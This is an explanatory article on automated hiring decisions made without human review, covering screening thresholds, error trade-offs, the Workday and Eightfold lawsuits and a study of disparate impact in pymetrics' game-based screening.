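# Automated decisions without human review in hiring, customer service, pricing and lending

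## What it means to decide without human review

In an automated decision, software produces an outcome for a person, and that outcome takes effect without anyone examining the case. Employers reject job applications this way, lenders refuse credit, shops set prices, and companies and public bodies sort or answer the messages people send them. In human review, someone with the information, time and authority to change the outcome examines the case. Many organisations that use such software still employ people who could do this, and their procedures often include a human decision point, where an employee could examine the case and change the outcome. It is often hard to tell from outside whether anyone actually examines the case.

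### One application, from submission to rejection

Kula sells software that employers use to collect and manage job applications, and its public help pages are detailed enough to trace an application from start to finish. Suppose someone applies through an employer's careers page for a job supervising delivery drivers, and the employer has switched on every automatic check. The checks run in a fixed order, according to Kula's *AI in application screening*.

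The applicant first answers the employer's must-have questions, such as whether she holds a driving licence and how many years of experience she has. A recruiter would read these answers and could phone someone who had evidently ticked the wrong box. According to Kula's *Knockout questions*, the software compares the answers with the employer's rejection rules one by one and rejects the applicant at the first rule she fully matches, with "no manual review needed". This applicant matches none, so she goes on to a fraud check, which replaces a recruiter's judgement about whether the application is genuine.

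The software next compares the résumé with a list of attributes, such as skills and education, that it has drawn from the recruiter's description of an ideal candidate. Attributes higher on the list count for more. The software produces a score, a rating of high, average or low for each attribute, and a short summary of strengths and gaps. A recruiter once did this first reading. The applicant's score is below the minimum that someone has chosen in the settings, so the software marks her as rejected and enters the reason "Below AI score threshold". In a manual process, a recruiter or hiring manager sets the cutoff with the applications in front of them.

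Whether a rejected applicant hears about the decision depends on another setting. Kula's *Rejecting a candidate* warns employers that the threshold and the rejection email are set separately, so an employer who sets only the threshold rejects people without telling them. Other suppliers let employers delay the message. Workday's *Steps*, part of its administrator guide, explains how a delay can keep a candidate from receiving a rejection immediately after applying, and Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications* lets employers choose a delay in business days. Applicants who receive a delayed rejection cannot tell that the software rejected them earlier.

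Kula leaves automatic rejection off by default and advises employers to check scores by hand for a while before turning it on. A recruiter can reverse a rejection by moving the applicant to another stage, but rejected applicants appear only under a "Rejected" filter, and the process doesn't require anyone to open it. This matters because ordinary software faults can make the scores wrong. Kula lists a past fault in which the software left out a résumé's "Languages" section, so applicants could score low on languages they had listed, a mistake anyone reading the résumé would have noticed.

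### Scores, thresholds and knockout rules

A score is a number that a model gives a case, usually an estimated probability or a degree of match. The model is a formula that weights facts about the case and combines them. People can set the weights, as Kula's customers do when they reorder the list of attributes, or a program can calculate them from past cases with known outcomes. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson from its course for programmers, uses a spam filter built on logistic regression, one of the simplest models of this type. The filter multiplies each feature of an email by its weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An output of 0.75 means an estimated 75% chance that the email is spam.

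Before a filter can act on an email's score, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which treatment changes. In Google's lesson, two emails score 0.99 and 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the first does. The model and the emails are the same, so the different outcome for the second email comes entirely from the threshold the filter's owner chose.

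A knockout rule is a fixed condition that rejects an application whatever else it says. Under a scoring system, by contrast, long experience can make up for a missing qualification. Kula's *Setting up AI screening criteria* advises employers who want to insist on a driving licence to use a knockout question, because the scoring model does not accept such conditions. Knockout rules are also applied literally. Ashby's guide gives the example of a rule that rejects anyone whose name contains the letter A.

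Most knockout rules are more routine and easier to defend. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found employers asking applicants at the outset whether they had the right to work in the country. ICO's *Key findings* does not count the result of such "kill questions" as a decision in the legal sense, because the software applies a fixed rule and evaluates nothing. The applicant is still rejected without human review, though, and even a simple rule can be unlawful. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, more than 200 people in all. HR Dive reported that, according to the complaint, one applicant was rejected immediately, applied again about a day later with a more recent date of birth and otherwise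 identical details, and was offered an interview. The company denied the allegations and paid $365,000 to settle in 2023.

Scores and thresholds were common in credit and email long before they were used in hiring. Lenders began scoring borrowers with statistical formulas in the mid-twentieth century, and spam filters spread with mass email around 2000. Credit scoring still works in much the same way. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) describes how an agency runs an algorithm over a person's payment history and debts and sends the lender a probability that the person will pay. The lender weighs this score with other factors but usually refuses credit when it is low. For that reason, the EU's highest court has held that the score itself can count as the decision.

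### Two kinds of error

With any threshold, software will wrongly accept some cases and wrongly reject others. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them could do it well. The base rate, the share of all cases that actually belong to the category the software is meant to identify, is 10%. The software scores everyone and recommends those who score above the threshold.

| Threshold | Recommended | Suitable people recommended | Unsuitable people recommended | Suitable people rejected | Precision | Recall |
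|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 475 | 95 | 380 | 5 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 240 | 80 | 160 | 20 | 33% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 60% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category. At a threshold of 0.5, 80 of the 240 people the software recommends are suitable, so its precision is one third. Recall is the share of cases in the category that the software finds. At the same threshold, it finds 80 of the 100 suitable people, so its recall is 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 saves the employer 120 interviews with unsuitable people, but the software then misses another 20 suitable people. According to Google's course, improving precision often worsens recall, and vice versa.

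The base rate, here the share of applicants who are suitable, matters more than most people expect. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants were suitable instead of 100, a model with its threshold at 0.5 that still found 80% of suitable applicants and let through the same proportion of unsuitable ones (160 of 900) would recommend 16 suitable applicants and about 174 unsuitable ones. Its precision would fall from 33% to about 8%. Overall accuracy, the figure that suppliers find easiest to advertise, hides this problem. In the original example, a program that rejected all 1,000 applicants would be right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the model with its threshold at 0.5.

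Who is harmed by the software's errors depends on what it is used to find. In hiring, it is used to find people to favour, so low recall hurts applicants. The employer seldom finds out, because it never meets the people it wrongly rejected. A spam filter or fraud check is used to find cases to block, so low precision hurts the honest people it wrongly flags. Precision and recall for the whole pool don't show whether one group fares worse than another, so regulators compare selection rates between groups using a measure called the impact ratio.

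The trade-off holds for a given model, but a better model can reduce both errors. In *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems*, Fofanah (2026) simulated screening the same applicants by exact keywords and by the meaning of the text. Matching by meaning wrongly rejected far fewer qualified applicants, with no loss of precision. The simulation shows how the choice of method can affect results, but not how often real employers reject qualified applicants because of keyword screening.

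### Four ways a human decision point disappears

In the simplest arrangement, every outcome, favourable or unfavourable, takes effect without an employee's involvement, as with a spam filter. Hiring software can work this way too, at least for one stage. In AOTAL's instructions to customers, a score above an upper threshold triggers a favourable action, and a score below a lower threshold triggers an unfavourable one. Employers can leave the candidates in between to staff or assign them an automatic action too, in which case nobody handles any application at that stage.

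More often in hiring, the software decides which applicants staff see. Staff interview and choose with some care, but only among those applicants. The application to the delivery firm ended at this screening stage, as did many of those that Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They used records from pymetrics, a company whose tests screened applicants for 156 employers, and split the scores at 0.5, as the company recommended. This put 41.8% of applications in the category "do not recommend". They treat that label as equivalent to rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read. At three minutes each, reading them would take one person 120 hours. An employer in this position can truthfully say that people make its hiring decisions, though this is true only for the applicants who got through the screening.

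In other cases, the software only recommends a decision and staff accept it by default. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the regulator's March 2026 report on recruitment, gives a case study in which a manager sees each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The manager has the information and authority that human review requires and clicks to complete each rejection, but does not really examine the reds. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as automated and the results for green candidates as human, even though they belong to the same hiring round.

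It seems to be common for employers to make automated decisions without realising it. The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, and most thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO judged that 16 were likely to be making automated ones, according to its *Introduction* to the same report. These figures can't be generalised to all employers, because the ICO chose companies that looked likely to use such tools and relied on information they volunteered rather than on an audit.

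Finally, the software may set the order in which staff review cases. Pinpoint advertises its *AI Match Score* as a way for recruiters to start with the best matches instead of reading applications in the order they arrive. The software sends no rejections, but a recruiter who stops reading after finding ten good candidates has rejected everyone ranked lower without seeing their applications. How much this matters depends on the number of applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on smaller pools in which applicants from the bottom half of the ranking still reached the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. When there are thousands of applications, those ranked low are much more likely to go unread.

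Researchers often classify oversight by the person's role in the decision process. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes one such scheme, from Methnani and colleagues, in which a human in the loop influences every decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in when needed, and a human out of the loop does neither. On an organisation chart, the manager with the red, amber and green scores would be in the loop. The four arrangements above instead depend on whether anyone examined the individual case. Each example in the sections that follow fits one or more of the four.

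### Why organisations automate, and how many do

High volume is usually the first reason to automate decisions. The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs, and applicants who write with generative AI are pushing such numbers up. A speaker told a forum held by SHRM (2026), the American association of human resources professionals, that recruiting leads other personnel work in its use of AI because organisations start "where the volume is highest and the friction is most obvious". Automation also speeds up decisions, which benefits employers and can benefit applicants and borrowers who prefer a quick answer. Suppliers design these tools to cut costs by reducing human labour.

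One argument for automation is consistency, since software applies the same rule to every application and a tired recruiter may not. Members of the public surveyed for the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* accepted that automation can make choices fairer and less biased, but worried it would introduce new biases. Both views are reasonable. A recruiter may occasionally overlook a résumé's languages section, but software with the same fault can miss it on every résumé laid out that way.

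Employers told the ICO that automated recruitment had shortened hiring, brought them stronger candidates at the final stage and improved retention. The regulator did not study outcomes, and many organisations have not checked them either. In a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human resources professionals, SHRM found that 56% do not formally measure whether their AI investments succeed.

The same survey has the best current US figures on how common the practice is. It found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in human resources, rising to 60% among the largest. These figures include uses such as scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so they don't measure how many applicants lose out before a person sees their application.

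Surveys that ask directly about rejection without human review give widely different results. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* draws on an online panel of 1,000 US human resources employees in March 2026. According to CPA Practice Advisor, 65% of the hiring managers in the panel said that AI rejects applicants before human review. In a Resume Genius survey, which the same outlet covered in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6% said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, while 19% said it screens some out under rules that people set. For Britain, the ICO quotes a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 recruitment and personnel staff reported automating rejections entirely. The questions differ, and all three companies sell services to applicants or employers. The 27% figure for the use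 of AI in recruiting is reasonably firm, but no figure for unreviewed rejections is as firm.

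## Workday and Eightfold: job applications scored before a recruiter reads them

Large employers often buy their screening software, so the company that builds the scoring model is usually not the one that is hiring. Two lawsuits in California will help settle what legal duties such suppliers have to applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job seekers allege that Workday's software puts older, Black, female and disabled applicants at a disadvantage. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, two women allege that, without their knowledge, Eightfold compiled reports on them and sold the reports to employers. No court has decided whether either company broke the law. The rulings so far concern which claims can go forward and who can join them.

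### What Workday's tools compute

Workday's personnel software has more than 11,500 customers worldwide, including over 60% of the Fortune 500, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). Its recruiting product runs the application page on an employer's website and stores what applicants submit. Subscribers can turn on a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which makes the first comparison between a résumé and a job, a task recruiters used to do by reading.

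Workday explained the feature in written answers to the plaintiffs' lawyers, which Judge Rita Lin quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The software extracts the skills requested in the job posting and the skills shown in the applicant's form, résumé or both. It then assesses how well the applicant's skills match the role and reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Applications without a result show as "pending" or "unable to score".

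Suppose a delivery firm's posting asks for route planning, staff scheduling and vehicle safety. An applicant who ran a depot for ten years but names none of those skills could get a worse label than a less experienced one who lists all three, depending on how much the software can infer from a job title. The label's effect depends on the employer. Workday says its AI cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer, so any cutoff would come from the employer's settings or from a recruiter's habit of opening the "strong" applications first.

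The plaintiffs also challenge two other features, Spotlight and Fetch. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's description of them to the court. Spotlight measures how well an application matches a requisition, the employer's internal record of a job to be filled. Fetch searches past applicants and brings some of them to a recruiter's attention. Those it does not select receive no rejection and may never learn about the opening. Workday says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them.

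The plaintiffs also allege in the complaint that another product, the Workday Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday's lawyers told Lin that the connector is only a bridge to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence at the time. Bot Mutiny's summary of the November 2026 filings does not list the connector among the challenged features.

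### Mobley v. Workday, 2023 to 2026

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), by the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340, which drew on Reuters reporting. The plaintiffs say this speed suggests that nobody reviewed the applications. They also argue that Morehouse College, a historically Black college on Mobley's résumé, could have revealed his race to the software. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools evaluate qualifications and do not consider protected characteristics.

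Federal discrimination law applies mainly to employers and employment agencies, and Mobley had never applied to work for Workday. In January 2024, Lin dismissed his first complaint because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. According to Proskauer, another law firm, he filed again the next month, adding the theories that Workday was an indirect employer or an agent of the employers using its software. An agent here is someone to whom an employer hands over part of its own work.

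On 12 July 2024 Lin allowed the agent theory to proceed. She thought it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Akin, a firm that tracks AI cases, notes that her reasoning relied heavily on the degree of automation. Lin said that the maker of Excel, by contrast, would not be liable as an agent if an employer used it to sort applicants by age and refused to interview anyone above a certain age. The plaintiffs say Workday's software does more than apply the employer's own criteria, because it recommends some candidates and rejects others.

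At that stage a judge takes the factual allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Lin held only that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as an agent. JD Supra's *Employment Law Update* overstates this by reporting that a judge "held that Workday acted as an 'agent'". Lin also rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The case has continued on disparate impact, the theory that a practice neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group.

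In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, a form of group lawsuit that people have to opt into one by one. It is open to applicants aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, so nobody could belong to the group. Lin replied with a definition. An applicant was denied a recommendation if all three of these conditions hold:

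1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

An automatic rejection meets the third condition but isn't required. Lin gave a "low" label from Candidate Skills Match as an example of a result that could qualify. She left open whether "fair" or "good" would also count and told the two sides to negotiate the cutoff. The standard of proof was low because the only consequence of her order was that the court would notify potential members. She expected to examine the evidence more closely later.

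Workday then argued that the disparate impact rule in the federal age discrimination law protects employees but not job applicants. HR Dive (2026) reported that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had reached the same conclusion. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026, partly because she found persuasive the federal employment regulator's longstanding view that the rule also protects applicants. Because courts are divided, the issue could return on appeal.

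In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that lawyer-client privilege may protect some bias-testing data that Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction. The plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying facts about how the tools performed, according to Epstein Becker Green. The plaintiffs may therefore have to measure any disparity themselves.

On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to the screening even when the applicant and the job are both in another state. She found a sufficient connection to California in the plaintiffs' allegation that Workday designs, develops and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, trace another part of the ruling to a 2023 California Supreme Court decision. Under that decision an agent is directly liable for what it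 does on an employer's behalf, so the applicants can pursue their California claim against Workday without first showing that an employer is liable.

Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software can screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as medical leave or a gap in employment, which tend to accompany a disability. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. A Workday spokesperson responded that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

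The plaintiffs asked Lin on 14 September 2026 to certify nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. By then more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective or were about to. On 10 November, Workday opposed the new classes and asked her to break up the collective. She will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

### Taking part in a decision

The plaintiffs argue that the software only has to take part in the decision, so their case does not depend on showing that it rejected anyone by itself. A recruiter with hundreds of applications has a reason to leave those labelled "low" until later. If older applicants get that label more often for reasons unrelated to the job, they compete on worse terms, even if a person makes each final decision. Lin accepted that this would be a legal injury. The harm is losing an equal chance to compete, so an applicant seeking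 an order to stop the practice needn't prove that she would have got the job. To claim damages, she may have to show more about her qualifications.

Workday's main answer is that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. It describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that a court would have to judge job by job whether it acted as an agent. This argument has some force, because the software's effect depends on how each recruiter uses it. It has no effect if the recruiter ignores the labels and reads every application, but it determines the outcome if the recruiter never opens those marked "low". None of the rulings has established which is closer to what recruiters do.

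Workday also points out that the features are optional. That limits who can sue, but it doesn't help Workday against applicants whom the software did score, and Lin's definition already excludes everyone else. It is hard to establish which applicants were scored. Workday now argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Applicants could hardly have such evidence themselves, since the label goes to the employer, and they depend on records that Workday and the employer control. Workday told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up the label an applicant received.

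In their declarations, the plaintiffs report applying to 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the filings, Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at both groups. If so, fewer than one in five of these employers could have used the AI, and many of the rejections must have another explanation.

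The comparison does not rule out age bias in the software, because it shows only that applicants were rejected with and without the features, not how often. A useful test would compare the share of older and younger applicants who reached an interview at employers with a feature on and at employers with it off. A wider gap between age groups where the feature was on would be evidence against Workday, even though most applicants of every age are rejected with or without it.

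The plaintiffs' long lists of rejections could also reflect either a biased tool or ordinary competition. Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs state that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, only about one in 2,700 people would get no offer after 100 applications, and Mobley's record would look very suspicious. But popular jobs are far harder to get. If 100 positions each drew 2,404 applications, the average among employers that used pymetrics' tests, and each led to one hire, about 96% of people with average chances who applied to all 100 would be rejected every time.

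Only a comparison between groups can separate the two, and the plaintiffs' evidence on age has a serious gap. Workday says their expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it. This is Workday's account of its opponents' evidence, and Lin has not yet ruled on it. In 2025 she suggested using graduation dates to estimate age when identifying people to notify. Unless the plaintiffs can use a similar estimate in their analysis, they will struggle to show that the tools disadvantaged older applicants.

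### What a fast rejection can and cannot show

A rejection that arrives within hours may come from the employer's own knockout rule rather than from AI. Software applying such a rule can reject an applicant at once without scoring or ranking her. Lin excluded applicants rejected this way from the collective if the employer alone chose the criteria, for the same reason that she would not hold the maker of a spreadsheet liable.

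An automated email doesn't prove that software made the decision either. Each of the four people who first joined Mobley reported at least one "automated" rejection for a job whose requirements they met, but a recruiter may have rejected the application by hand and let the system send the message. A slow reply doesn't prove that a person made the decision, because employers can delay the email after an immediate automatic rejection. All the routes below can look the same to an applicant.

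| How the rejection came about | Workday's AI involved? | Covered by the May 2025 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| An answer triggers a rule the employer wrote | No | No |
| A recruiter reads an unscored application and rejects it | No | No |
| A recruiter sees a "low" label and rejects without reading further | Yes | Probably |
| A recruiter fills the job from the "strong" group and never opens a "fair" application | Yes | Unsettled |
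| The AI's result itself triggers the rejection | Yes | Yes, though Workday says its AI cannot do this without the employer's participation |

The largest number in the case is also easily mistaken for a count of rejections by AI. When it argued against notifying applicants, Workday told Lin that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" during the period the collective covers. Workday was counting unsuccessful applications at employers that use its system, whatever the reason for the rejection. The total includes applications that recruiters turned down after reading the résumé and those that failed a knockout question. It also counts applications rather than people, and one person may have sent hundreds.

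The total isn't surprising for ordinary hiring on this scale. Applications exceeded offers by about 330 million in 2024 alone, and the period covers more than four years. Workday used the total to argue that the group would be unmanageably large. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits in her definition. According to Bot Mutiny, the November 2026 filings give no count of applicants whom the software rejected.

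### Eightfold's match score

Eightfold's software also ranks applicants for large employers, but the lawsuit against it does not depend on proving bias. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed it in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied to PayPal for two senior product manager jobs in December 2025, through web pages with "eightfold.ai" in their addresses. Bhaumik, a project manager, applied to Microsoft in July 2025 and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview, and both allege that they had no chance to see or correct what Eightfold had told the employers about them.

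Much of what is public about the score comes from *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, in which Kistler and Bhaumik quote a blog post by one of Eightfold's engineers. The software first uses a language model to turn the résumé and the job description into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. It can then treat a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer as similar, despite their different titles.

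The software next calculates more specific features, including the overlap between the applicant's skills and those the job requires, seniority, her past job titles and how closely her former employers resemble the one hiring. It also compares her with the hiring manager and with people the employer considers ideal for the role. The plaintiffs add that it estimates "hireability", the likelihood that she would join a company like the one hiring.

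Finally, a model combines these features into a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, which employers can use to sort applicants. Eightfold trained the model on tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate with a job where the outcome was known. Eightfold describes this as ranking candidates by "likelihood of success", but its marketing lists interviews, offers and hires as examples of those outcomes. A model trained on them would mainly predict whom employers will choose, which may differ from who would do the job well.

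The plaintiffs allege that employers typically review only highly ranked candidates and often discard the rest before anyone looks at them. They do not identify a cutoff score, and they do not know their own scores. They cite Eightfold's privacy policy for the claim that the company takes professional information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. But they allege only "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove, that Eightfold used their own social media profiles, location data and browsing activity to evaluate them. Fortune (2026) reported that Eightfold disputes the claims.

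### A hiring score as a consumer report

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to regulate companies that kept files on people and sold them to lenders, insurers and employers. The law defines a consumer report as any communication by a consumer reporting agency about a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living, if someone uses it or expects to use it to judge eligibility for credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information, for a fee, to supply reports to others. Companies that run background checks on job applicants already work under these rules.

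If the Match Score is a consumer report, PayPal would have had to tell Kistler in a separate document that it planned to obtain one, get her permission, and certify to Eightfold that it was following the law. Before rejecting her application because of the report, it would have had to send her a copy and a summary of her rights. Fisher Phillips (2026), a firm that advises employers, explains that the employer must then wait a reasonable time before acting and notify the applicant again if it goes ahead with the rejection. Eightfold would have to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, show applicants their information on request and investigate errors they reported.

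Those steps would make it hard to reject someone within minutes because of a low score. It is less clear how they would apply to an employer that interviews the top 20 people on a ranked list and ignores everyone else. The plaintiffs argue that a low ranking is already an adverse action. An employer could reply that it made no decision about people whose applications it never reached.

Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argues that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the law does not cover software that analyses information people have provided themselves, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). On this view, a Match Score is like a recruiter's own notes on a résumé rather than a report from an outside agency.

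Much therefore depends on where Eightfold gets its information. Its description is persuasive if it compares only what the applicant submitted with what the employer wants, but it looks more like a background-check company if it adds facts about her from elsewhere. Training the model on other people's careers falls in between, since those records affect her score but aren't about her. National Law Review raises a possible exemption for information that comes only from a company's own dealings with the person it is reporting on, such as a shop telling a lender how a customer paid. Eightfold would find it difficult to use this exemption if it drew on outside sources.

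In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the Act, took a position close to the plaintiffs'. It said that a company supplying hiring scores could count as a consumer reporting agency if it used public data or other employers' data to produce the scores, or if it collected data to train a scoring algorithm. Built In reported that the agency withdrew this guidance in 2025. The plaintiffs can no longer rely on it as the agency's official interpretation, but the law itself has not changed, and the court can still interpret it independently.

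Polenberg (2026), in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, argues that the plaintiffs are stretching a 1970 law to make developers responsible for something legislators should decide. Congress wrote a definition that covers employment and "personal characteristics", although nobody was thinking of language models at the time. The plaintiffs also quote a member of that Congress who worried about a "stolid and unthinking machine" making people unemployable. This history helps their case, but it doesn't settle whether a software supplier is an agency that sells reports.

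The damages could be considerable. A wilful violation of the federal law carries damages of $100 to $1,000, and California's equivalent allows $10,000 or the person's actual losses, whichever is greater. The proposed nationwide class includes only US residents who applied for jobs in the US and whom Eightfold's tools evaluated. JD Supra calls the exposure "astronomical", but it applies the federal amounts to a database of a billion profiles, and having a profile there would not be enough to put someone in the class.

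The Eightfold claim concerns secrecy, so the plaintiffs can win without showing that the score treated any group worse than another. Even an equally accurate score could break the law if applicants never had the chance to see it. Disclosure would not resolve the claim against Workday, because its labels could still put older people at a disadvantage. Mobley needs data on groups, including applicants' ages, which his side lacks, while Kistler needs to show what Eightfold collected, what it sent to employers and what it failed to disclose.

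Experts have suggested that there have been so few lawsuits over AI hiring tools partly because many applicants do not know when an employer is using one, according to Claims Journal. If Kistler wins, notices would tell applicants about the tools, and a copy of the report would let them correct a wrong job title or a missing qualification. An estimate such as "hireability" would be much harder to dispute, since there may be no fact to check it against.

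The case has since moved to federal court in the Northern District of California, where it was still at the pleading stage in late April 2026, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In September, Epstein Becker Green still described it as a test of whether consumer reporting laws apply to a supplier that scores applicants.

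## Pymetrics: one vendor's tests used by 156 employers

Pymetrics screens job applicants with online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records of 4,197,168 applications, which 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. The researchers had far more data than the plaintiffs suing Workday, who have none on applicants' ages, or the women suing Eightfold, who do not know their scores. Pymetrics shared the data voluntarily and could ask the researchers to delete confidential information, but it could not block their findings.

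The researchers wanted to know whether the software recommended applicants from some racial groups less often than others, and whether employers' reliance on the same vendor meant that the same people were turned down by one employer after another.

### From games to a recommendation

Employers that use pymetrics send applicants to its website to play 12 or 16 short games. These measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and willingness to take risks, which one game tests with popping balloons. The software scores applicants only on how they play, without using their names, race or résumés. Recruiters traditionally made the first selection from résumés, which can count against people who lack the usual schools and employers, and pymetrics' founders hoped games would be fairer.

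For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier, a model that sorts cases into two categories. At least 50 of the client's current employees in the role play the games, and the model is trained to distinguish their results from profiles drawn at random from the pymetrics database. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) describes the chosen employees as "top performers". The employer influences the model mainly by choosing these employees.

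A model built this way favors applicants who play like the chosen employees. If those employees share habits unrelated to the work, it can favor those habits too. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of job performance, so they could not tell whether the people the software recommended would have done the job better than the people it rejected.

Pymetrics marks applications that score below 0.5, which are 41.8% of the total, as "do not recommend", though some employers see red, yellow and green labels instead, or five bands. The researchers count "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is reasonable given an average of 2,404 applications per position. But they had no record of what employers did with the recommendations, and practice probably varied.

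Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics keeps the results for 330 days. If an applicant applies to another pymetrics client during that time, a model scores her stored results, so a poor performance can count against her again.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators calculate the impact ratio as follows:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

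The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass. Under the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC uses, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Small groups can produce low ratios by chance, so the researchers also required the gap to be statistically significant, using this test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A gap counts as significant if the absolute value of z is at least 1.96. If the groups had the same chance of passing, a gap that large would appear about 5% of the time.

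Suppose the software recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants for a job, an impact ratio of 0.67. With ten applicants in each group, the z-score is only 0.89, and the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 white and 200 Black applicants, the z-score is 5.2, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues say a position shows adverse impact when a group's ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant.

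Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may be able to show that the test serves a business need, and the researchers could not tell whether a fairer test would have served the same need. A 2025 executive order critical of disparate impact liability has also left it unclear how far federal agencies will pursue such cases.

### Passing overall and failing in particular jobs

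Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, above 0.8. Audits required by New York City pool results similarly. In its 2023 audit, which covered the last year of the researchers' data, BABL AI reported a ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants and gave the product a "pass". Pymetrics ran the tests itself, and BABL AI checked them.

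US guidelines, however, apply the test to each job separately, because employers hire for one job at a time. Bommasani and colleagues could do this for Black applicants at the 772 positions where enough applicants had stated their race. They found adverse impact at 136 of them (17.6%). With so many comparisons, some positions will show adverse impact by chance, so the researchers applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. That left 82 positions (10.6%).

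An invented example with two jobs shows how a supplier can pass overall and still fail in particular jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse job | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 448 of 800 (56%) | 1.00 |
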